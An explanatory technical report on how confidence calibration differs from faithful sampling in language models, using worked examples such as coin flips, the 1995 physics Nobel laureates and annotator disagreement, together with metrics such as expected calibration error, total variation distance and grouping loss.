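# Confidence calibration and faithful sampling in language models: why a calibrated model can still give acceptable answers in the wrong proportions

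## Two requirements: being right as often as confident, and answering in the right proportions

A large language model generates text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software around it uses these probabilities to draw one at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The probabilities matter for two separate reasons. Users may want to know how far to trust an answer, and they may want the model to spread its answers over several options in particular proportions.

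The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, Canberra. On questions like this, a useful model has confidence calibration, meaning that its confidence in an answer matches how often answers it gives with that confidence are right. A well-calibrated model can still lack faithful sampling, which means giving answers in the right proportions. For example, if a user asks a model to "Answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70% of the time", either answer is acceptable, so a single reply can't show whether the model follows the instruction. The user would have to send the request many times and count the replies.

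### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \ldots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose that after the coin prompt the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.3 and "tails" a probability of 0.7. The software draws one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text to get probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

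Temperature, written $T$, changes the odds before the draw. The software divides every logit by $T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$\pi_i(T) = \frac{\pi_i^{1/T}}{\pi_1^{1/T} + \ldots + \pi_K^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the coin's 0.3 and 0.7 become about 0.16 and 0.84, and at $T = 2$ they become about 0.40 and 0.60. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as $T$ grows, the options approach equal odds. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. So a model whose token probabilities match the coin exactly will answer "heads" only about half as often as it should at $T = 0.5$.

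Most replies run to more than one token, and many different replies can carry the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of one reply is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the text before it. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum over all replies $z$ that amount to it:

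$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \sum_{z \,\text{means}\, a} \Pr(z \mid x)$$

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, this sum covers too many possible texts to compute, so in practice people estimate it by calling the model repeatedly and counting the answers. The effect of temperature is also harder to reason about for whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature raises the uncertainty of a single choice from a fixed list, but they dispute the common belief that it makes a language model's texts more diverse.

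Users of some current models cannot change the temperature. A request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. Anyone measuring how often such a model gives each answer can therefore do so only at the provider's setting.

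### Confidence calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the definition of calibration now common in machine learning with a simple example. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer given with a confidence of 0.8 can be either right or wrong.

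Real data are finite and confidences rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Expected calibration error, which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Naeini and others (2015), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

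Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number that fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 with confidence 0.80 and 100 with confidence 0.95. If 80 of the first group and 75 of the second are correct, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0 and 0.20. Each bin has half the weight, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

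The formula does not specify how to obtain the confidence. For an image classifier, it is the probability the model assigns to the label it picks. A language model produces free text, so the researcher has to choose a method for estimating confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 such methods and sorts them into three kinds.

- **Token probability.** The researcher reads off the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer and combines them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, so that a long answer does not score lower merely for being long.
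- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The researcher asks the same question several times and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven replies in ten amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer before counting.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes the figure itself. Kim and Kang use a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct".

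Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests one in which the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the scale. The confidence score is the average of all ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities, rather than the single digit the model writes.

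These figures are not interchangeable, and even one kind of figure depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They held every answer and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error. An expected calibration error is therefore hard to compare with any other unless it is reported with its source of confidence and, for token probabilities, the prompt.

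Calibration also depends on training. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration by agreement in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that reasoned step by step first were not reliably calibrated, and neither were post-trained models, which developers train further to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks.

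### Faithful sampling

A calibration score requires marking each answer right or wrong, but some requests have no single correct answer. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any number in that range is as good as any other, so there is no correct one to compare the model's confidence with. They named calibration as the closest existing measure but found it insufficient for judging a sampled distribution, so they measured the distance between the model's distribution and the even one instead.

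In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) distinguish the two requirements explicitly, though only in passing. They say that work on calibration aligns confidence with accuracy on tasks that have one answer, whereas they study sampling from a target distribution over several acceptable answers. Their account of calibration is a little narrow, because it mentions only token probabilities as a source of confidence, but the distinction does not depend on that detail.

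An acceptable answer is one that would count as valid if the model gave it on its own. The target distribution assigns each acceptable answer $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ the probability $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ with which the model ought to give it. For the coin the prompt spells these out as 0.3 and 0.7. In other cases they are implicit, and somebody has to work out what they should be. To test a model, Misaki and Akiba call it $K$ times with the same prompt and a fresh random seed each time, and record the share $\hat{q}_i$ of calls that return $a_i$. One of the distances they use is total variation distance:

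$$d_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat{q}_i - p_i|$$

The total variation distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. A model that answers "tails" on all 100 calls has a distance of $\frac{1}{2}(|0 - 0.3| + |1 - 0.7|) = 0.3$ from the coin's target of 30% heads and 70% tails, even though each answer was acceptable.

Faithful sampling refers to answers collected in separate, independent calls. Renda and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting samples: sending one fixed prompt repeatedly, and having the model write a series of samples in one text. In a series, each new sample depends on the ones already written, so a model that has just produced eight tails in a row can compensate by writing some heads. In separate calls, the model has no access to its other answers, so the proportions have to come from its probabilities. A product that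 answers thousands of users also uses separate calls, and the users never see one another's replies.

Side by side, the two requirements are:

| | Confidence calibration | Faithful sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$ for every $c$ | $\Pr(\text{answer} = a_i \mid \text{prompt } x) = p_i$ for every $i$ |
| Data | Many questions with known answers | Many independent calls with one prompt |
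| Standard of comparison | The share of answers that are correct | The target distribution |
| Common score | Expected calibration error | Total variation distance |

The two requirements are easiest to confuse when confidence is measured by how often a model's answers agree, because both tests then start by counting answers. Say a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia 100 times and gets "Canberra" 80 times. To test calibration, the researcher takes 0.8 as the confidence in "Canberra", gathers other questions whose most common answer also has a share of about 0.8, and checks whether about 80% of those answers are right. To test the coin, the researcher compares the counts of heads and tails directly with 30 and 70, without judging correctness or using other questions.

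### One word for both

Papers use "calibration" in more than one sense, and the older sense compares confidence with outcomes. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to a test published in 1958 by the statistician David Cox, which checked whether a forecaster's probabilities for yes-or-no events varied too much or too little. A 2005 study found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues later showed that a modern image classifier with 110 layers had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer design did not. On most of their datasets, a single temperature fitted on labelled examples held back from training corrected much of the problem without changing which label received the highest probability.

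This is how temperature came to have two uses. Calibration researchers fit it to data so that confidence matches accuracy, while people using language models set it by hand to get more or less variety. Neither group sets it to make heads come up 30% of the time.

Calibration has two further senses for language models, and both compare a probability with an outcome. Next-token calibration means that, for example, about 30% of the tokens that a model gives a 30% probability actually come next in the text. Semantic calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested through agreement, applies the same idea to the meaning of whole answers.

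Some papers use "calibration" to mean what this report calls faithful sampling, or something close to it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) distinguishes sentences with one proper continuation ("the Eiffel Tower is in...") from sentences with several (a weighted coin came up...). It calls a model calibrated if its token probabilities are proportional to the numbers in the prompt. For example, when somebody draws blindly from 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, "blue" should get a probability of 98/197 and "red" 99/197. This is the condition in the right-hand column of the table, checked on token probabilities instead of counted answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) states that it uses the word "in a distributional sense" and does not mean uncertainty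 about what is true.

Even papers that separate the two ideas sometimes confuse them. Misaki and Akiba list Lovering and colleagues among the works that align confidence with accuracy, although Lovering and colleagues distinguish that comparison from their own. Renda and colleagues call calibration insufficient but later describe a model as "poorly calibrated" for independent sampling, where they can only mean that its proportions are off. A claim that a model is well calibrated is about confidence if the model's probabilities were compared with a record of right and wrong answers, and about sampling if they were compared with a set of required proportions. From here on, "calibration" on its own means confidence calibration.

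### Where the proportions matter

In many games the best strategy is random. The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each move at random a third of the time. Suppose a model plays rock on half its turns and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. The model's mistake is in how often it plays each move, since every move is legal and none is a mistake by itself.

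Simulated populations raise the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents or for people in a social simulation. If 60% of a real population agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" on every call gives a plausible reply each time but produces a population with no dissent. Misaki and Akiba include representing collective opinion among the tasks that depend on sampling from a distribution.

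Recommendations are the case closest to everyday use. Lovering and colleagues imagine a city with hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model that always recommends the same one, perhaps because of something as incidental as its name. Each user gets a good dinner, but the repetition harms the other restaurants and customers as a group, and this becomes visible only across many conversations. Lovering and colleagues also mention recommendations of job candidates and colleges, where the stakes are higher.

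For a coin flip or rock-paper-scissors, a developer can have ordinary software draw a random number and pass the result to the model, and this works well. It works less well for requests such as "tell me a random city", where, as Baldelli and colleagues point out, the distribution is implicit and the valid answers cannot be listed in advance, so the model has to choose. They also argue that the usual training does little to reward making such choices in the right proportions. Pretraining optimizes the prediction of the next token in existing text, and later training rewards success at a task, compliance, or replies that raters prefer. A rater who sees one city at a time cannot mark down a model for naming the same one on every call.

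## Why a good calibration score leaves the proportions open

A model can do well on a calibration test and still give its answers in the wrong proportions, for three separate reasons. First, some questions have several right answers, so a model can answer correctly every time and still give one of them too often. Second, the test averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Third, the software that samples the reply can change the proportions after the model has computed its probabilities.

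### Several right answers

Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so the request "Name a 1995 Nobel laureate in physics" has two right answers. Suppose the target distribution requires each name on half of the calls, though other targets are possible. One model answers "Perl" every time, with a confidence of 1. It is always right, so its expected calibration error on questions like this is 0. Its total variation distance from the target is

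$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|1 - 0.5| + |0 - 0.5|\bigr) = 0.5$$

which is as far as a model can get from an even split while giving only right answers.

Another model answers "Perl" on half of its calls and "Reines" on the other half, so its distance from the target is 0. If a researcher measures the model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, that confidence is only 0.5, because each name makes up half of the answers. Both names are right, so the model's accuracy over a set of such questions is 1. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.5, and it looks badly underconfident only because it follows the target.

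The conflict arises because the two kinds of probability have different sums. Write $c_i$ for the probability that answer $a_i$ is correct and $q_i$ for the share of calls on which the model gives it. Each call returns one answer, so the frequencies of all possible answers sum to 1. Several answers can be correct at once, so the correctness probabilities sum to the expected number of correct answers:

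$$\sum_i q_i = 1 \qquad\qquad \sum_i c_i = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of correct answers}]$$

If $k$ answers are certain to be correct, each has $c_i = 1$, and these values sum to $k$, which is 2 for Perl and Reines. If a model gives only those $k$ answers, their average frequency is $1/k$, so the average gap between correctness and frequency is $1 - 1/k$ no matter how the model divides its calls among them. A request to name a US state has 50 right answers, so the gap is 0.98.

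When a question has exactly one right answer, both sums are 1, so an answer's frequency can equal its probability of being correct. Agreement among samples is therefore a reasonable measure of confidence for a question like the capital of Australia, but the frequency and the probability can still differ. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that methods for estimating uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

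Correcting a model's answers can also distort the proportions in which it gives them. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) study model editing, which changes a trained model's response to a particular prompt and similar prompts. Existing editing methods target one answer per correction. Qiu and colleagues note that raising the probability of that answer suppresses other plausible answers, and that the effect spreads to similar questions. If an edit made "Perl" certain, the model would answer correctly on every call but never answer "Reines".

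### Averages over prompts

Suppose two coins are flipped equally often. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each prompt names one of the coins and asks for the result of a flip, and the target distribution is that coin's odds. The model gives heads a probability of 0.5 whichever coin is named. Heads comes up in half of all the flips, so the model is calibrated, but for each coin its distribution is a total variation distance of 0.3 from the target.

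*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example. A model may forecast 50% for a coin it has correctly identified as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Both forecasts are calibrated, but only the first gives the coin's true odds.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond Calibration*. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. Even so, the risk could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. High accuracy does not rule this out. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that makes the best possible decision in every case, although all of its probabilities are wrong. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time, another always does, and both are tossed equally often. A model that gives heads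 80% for both coins is calibrated and picks the likelier side each time, but its probability is off by 0.2 for each coin.

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) calls calibration a weak condition because a model can satisfy it by forecasting the overall rate for every prompt. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases that make the error in such a forecast measurable. In one set, the model reads a memo about a scientific paper and estimates the probability that a journal or conference accepts it. A fixed rule decides each outcome from the paper's qualities and a random adjustment not given in the memo. The researchers know the whole process, so they can calculate the exact chance of acceptance for each memo by summing over the hidden states that fit it. Overall, 24.1% of papers are accepted. A model that reports 0.241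 for every memo is calibrated, even though one of the memos describes a paper whose true chance is 0.860.

This comparison is rarely possible with real data because each question usually has only one recorded outcome. Knowing whether a paper was accepted, for example, doesn't show that its chance of acceptance was 0.860.

### Stricter definitions of calibration

Expected calibration error, as researchers usually compute it, considers only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues set out three definitions, from the loosest to the strictest:

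- **Top-label calibration.** Among prompts where the model's highest probability is $s$, the answer with that probability is correct in a share $s$ of cases.
- **Classwise calibration.** The same holds for each answer separately. Among prompts where the model gives answer $a_i$ a probability of $s$, that answer is correct in a share $s$ of cases.
- **Joint calibration.** Among prompts where the model gives the same complete list of probabilities, every answer on the list is correct as often as its probability requires.

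These definitions come from classification, where each case has one recorded label, so "correct" here means that an answer matches the label.

Top-label calibration places no condition on the less likely answers. Suppose a model always gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The model is top-label calibrated, but it swaps the probabilities of B and C, so each is off by 0.2. Checking for classwise calibration would reveal this error.

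It would miss the one below, where the model handles three equally common prompts:

| Prompt | Model's probabilities for A, B, C | True probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |

The model gives A a probability of 0.4 on both prompt 1 and prompt 2. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, so A is correct 40% of the time across the two prompts. The errors for B and C also cancel, so the model is classwise calibrated even though it is off by 0.1 on every prompt. It is not jointly calibrated, because when it gives the list 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, A is correct 50% of the time instead of 40%.

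Even joint calibration does not reveal the error on the two coins, because the model gives both the same list of probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, and that list matches the average over both coins. Joint calibration is also hard to test, since the test needs many prompts for which the model gives the same list of probabilities.

Multicalibration addresses the averaging by requiring calibration within each of several chosen groups of prompts. If each coin forms a group, the 50% forecast fails. But someone has to choose the right groups, and small samples distort the result. Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error from recorded outcomes, using the largest gap in any group. The estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, even for the true probabilities, which have no such error. So a nonzero estimate on a small data set may be noise.

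### What a proper scoring rule adds

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting the answer that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the answer that occurred. Expected calibration error is not strictly proper, since the 50% forecast for the two coins scores 0, as the true odds would.

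Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, showed how to split the expected penalty into parts that include grouping loss and irreducible loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a version with three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

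$S$ is the model's list of probabilities, and $Q$ is the true list for the individual prompt. $C$ is the average of the true lists over all prompts that receive the same $S$, and $Y$ is the outcome. For the Brier score, $d$ is the sum of squared differences. Calibration loss measures how far $S$ is from $C$, and grouping loss measures how far $C$ is from $Q$. Irreducible loss is the randomness in $Y$ that remains even when the forecaster knows $Q$.

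The group average equals the 50% forecast, so the calibration loss is 0. Each coin's true probabilities of heads and tails both differ from the average by 0.3, so the grouping loss is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. The table compares this forecast with two others for the same coins.

| Probability of heads for the two coins | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Total variation distance |
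|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 is overconfident and has the worst calibration error of the three, but its probabilities are only a third as far from the coins' odds as those of the perfectly calibrated model in the top row. Anyone who chose between these two models by calibration error would pick the one whose probabilities are further from the odds.

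The Brier score ranks them correctly, but a single score is hard to interpret. If both coins were fair, the 50% forecast would still score 0.50 with no calibration loss, but the whole penalty would be irreducible. A record with one flip per prompt, and no information about which coin was flipped, would look the same in both cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15, whose probabilities could be perfect or poor depending on how random the task is. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more informative because the irreducible loss is the same for both. The scores in the top two rows differ by 0.16, which is exactly the difference in their average squared distance from the true odds.

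Recalibration, such as the temperature fitting that Guo and colleagues used, cannot separate the coins. It replaces each probability with a new one, so two coins that start with the same probability still share one afterwards. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, warns that the common practice of training a classifier and then calibrating it can overlook grouping loss for this reason. He traces the term to a 2014 paper by Kull and Flach, who advised training a new model to reduce the loss. Recalibration can even increase grouping loss. As *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) explains, a correction that maps two different confidence values to the same number removes a distinction the model had made.

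Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate the minimum grouping loss of a network in practice. They take the cases to which the network gives similar confidence, divide them into regions according to its internal features, and compare accuracy between regions. If the cases with a confidence of 0.7 split into equal halves with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities must be off by at least 0.1 on average. The method misses differences within each region, so the true loss may be larger.

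They tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 unusual pictures of familiar things, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. One recalibrated model was strongly overconfident on some of the pictures and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. A text classifier trained on five topics showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five new topics and no evidence of it on the topics it was trained on. These are classifiers rather than chatbots, but the results suggest that a calibration score is least informative about individual prompts when the prompts differ from the training data.

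### Two answers to the same prompt

Two independent outcomes for each prompt give information that one outcome does not. If both coins were fair, two flips of the same coin would match half the time. With the 80% coin, both flips are heads 64% of the time and both are tails 4% of the time, so they match in 68% of pairs. The 20% coin gives the same figure. Someone who cannot tell the coins apart, but can flip each coin they are given twice, can therefore tell from the match rate that the coins are not fair.

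The same calculation gives the size of the error. Over both coins, a pair is two heads with a probability of $(0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34$. If 50% were right for each coin, the figure would be 0.25. The difference is 0.09, which is $0.3^2$, the square of the gap between the forecast and each coin's odds. In general, for any answer $y$ and any group of prompts that a model cannot tell apart,

$$\Pr(Y_1 = y, Y_2 = y) - \Pr(Y_1 = y)^2 = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(p(y)\bigr)$$

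where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two outcomes and $p(y)$ is the true probability of $y$, which varies from prompt to prompt.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model learns to predict both answers to a prompt, and it sees the first before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who copies: a student who knows the material gains nothing from a neighbour's answer. After one heads, a model that cannot tell the coins apart should raise its probability of another heads from 0.5 to 0.68. A model that knows which coin it has should leave its probability unchanged. The estimate of the squared error is

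$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\bigl(p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\bigr)$$

where $p_1(y)$ is the model's probability for $y$ as the first answer and $p_2(y \mid y)$ is its probability for $y$ again after seeing it once. For the coins this is $0.5 \times (0.68 - 0.5) = 0.09$.

They call a model second-order calibrated if its probabilities are right on average within such groups and it correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary around them. They prove that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated at predicting pairs. For such a model, an estimated variance of 0.0001 for some answer guarantees that the model's probability is within about 0.045 of the truth on at least 95% of the prompts with that estimate. The estimate measures the size of the error but not its direction, so the model would report an error of about 0.3 but could not identify which coin favours heads.

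The guarantee assumes that the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. For questions with two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues also offer a correction that works without this assumption. For each prompt in a separate set with two recorded answers per prompt, it multiplies the model's error on one answer by its error on the other. For the 50% forecast, the product is $+0.25$ when the flips match and $-0.25$ when they differ, so it averages $0.68 \times 0.25 - 0.32 \times 0.25 = 0.09$, as before.

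The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true proportions were approximately known. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each label. Their best model estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. For an ensemble of eight ordinary networks, the estimate based on their disagreement was 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding classes. The ensemble's calibration error stayed at 0.03, while its squared error nearly tripled to 0.148.

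The method also works on text with several acceptable answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests about the digits of π. A true reply about a 6 could give the numeral, spell it out or say that it is even, so any one reply may have a low probability merely because there are many good ones. Comparing each reply's probability before and after showing the model that same reply corrects for this. The resulting score gave a roughly accurate upper limit on the share of false statements, although it failed on some malformed replies.

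Pairs of flips determine only the variance of the true probabilities, and very different collections of coins can have the same variance. Suppose 18% of coins always land heads, 18% always land tails and 64% are fair. Their flips match in 68% of pairs, the same share as for the 80% and 20% coins, but a forecast of 50% is now exactly right for the fair coins and wrong by 0.5 for the rest. It takes four flips per coin to tell these collections apart. The probability of four heads in a row is 0.22 in the new collection and about 0.21 in the old one.

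*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to any number $k$ of independent answers per prompt. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power $k$. With four answers per prompt, that factor is 16 for a coin flip and 10,000 for a question with ten options. Dai and colleagues tested small values of $k$ on cases where they knew the exact probabilities. They found that a model can closely match the pattern of a few repeated outcomes and still be far from the distribution of the true probabilities. Using more outcomes per prompt narrowed the gap.

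### From probabilities to replies

As with the 30/70 coin earlier, a model with exactly the right token probabilities can still answer in the wrong proportions, depending on how the software picks a token. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model can give "heads" a token probability of exactly 0.7 and still answer "heads" more or less than 70% of the time.

| Drawing rule | Share of "heads" | Share of "tails" | Total variation distance |
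|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.14 |
| Always the most likely token | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |

Suppose the model also writes that it is 70% confident in heads. The coin does land heads 70% of the time, so the stated confidence is correct in all three rows. A researcher who reads the token probabilities before the software applies the temperature will also find 0.7 each time. Only a count of the replies reveals the change. Nakkiran and colleagues took confidence from counted replies at temperature 1, so their results may not hold for a product that runs at a different temperature.

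Other sampling rules discard unlikely tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lists three common ones. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and min-p sampling drops tokens below a probability threshold. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ never produces the third answer and raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.67 and 0.33.

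When answers are longer than one token, the drawing rule can change which answer is most common. Say a model asked for a random city gives "Boston" a probability of 0.4 and "New York" and "New Orleans" 0.3 each. If "New" is a token of its own, its probability as the first token is 0.6. A temperature of 0.5 preserves the ranking of the tokens at each step, but it raises "New" to 0.69, so New York and New Orleans get about 35% each and Boston falls to 31%. If the software always takes the most likely token, Boston never appears, even though it is the model's most likely answer.

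Qiu and colleagues designed an editing method that sets the probability of each acceptable answer's first token to the share of people who gave that answer, and pushes the probabilities of its remaining tokens towards 1. Sampling at temperature 1 should then produce each complete answer in about the right proportion. The method is simplest when every answer starts with a different token. If several answers start with "New", the probability of that token doesn't determine how often the reply will be "New York".

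### What counts as correct

Every calibration test needs an answer key, and researchers use three kinds. The key may accept any valid answer, only the one answer recorded for each prompt (such as the way a coin landed or the label that one annotator chose), or only the answer that most people gave. The same model's calibration score can be perfect or poor depending on the key.

In this example, each question in a large set has two acceptable answers, one chosen by 70% of people and the other by 30%. The target is for the model to give the answers in those same proportions. Its confidence is the share of its responses that give its most common answer. The middle three columns show expected calibration error under each key.

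| Model's behaviour | Any valid answer | One recorded answer | Majority answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its answers 70/30, like people | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always gives the minority answer | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

If the answer key accepts any valid answer, a model scores better by being certain, whichever valid answer it is certain of. A model that always gives the majority answer therefore gets the same score as one that always gives the minority answer. A key that accepts only the majority answer gives these two models different scores, but it also penalizes a model that gives each answer as often as people do.

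*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on real data. The study used pairs of sentences chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers built an ideal classifier that reported the exact human shares for every pair. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 1, but its average confidence was about 0.75, which gave it an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for this task, had an error of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the classifier that matched the human shares exactly.

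Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the shares of people choosing each label fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. On individual sentence pairs, Baan and colleagues found fewer severe errors after scaling, but also fewer pairs on which the model matched people almost exactly. A classifier that matched the human shares exactly would have to move away from them to get a perfect calibration score against majority labels.

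The key with one recorded answer is the most useful for judging proportions. In the table, its calibration error equals the total variation distance in every row, because all the questions have the same 70/30 split. When the true proportions differ between prompts, as with the two coins, the errors cancel and the calibration error is 0 again. The key also tests only the stated confidence, so a model that always answers "heads" for the 70% coin and states a confidence of 70% gets a perfect score.

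Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models against recorded answers, and their explanation of the good results also shows why a calibrated model can still get the proportions wrong. Pretraining minimizes log loss on recorded text. If a model gave its most common answer a 70% share on some questions but that answer was right on only 60% of them, lowering the share on all of those questions would reduce the loss. The researchers argue that training makes such simple improvements, and they prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. The model that gives 50% to both coins cannot reduce its loss by changing all its 50% forecasts uniformly, so it has to learn to tell the coins apart to do better.

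### When matching probabilities are enough

The frequencies of a model's answers approach the target proportions as the number of calls grows, provided certain conditions hold. The model's probability for each acceptable answer must equal the target for each prompt separately, as Baan and colleagues require in their definition of calibration to human judgments. That probability must include every reply that amounts to the answer, and it must come from the same prompt that users will send. The software must sample from these probabilities unchanged, at temperature 1 and without discarding tokens, and each call must be independent.

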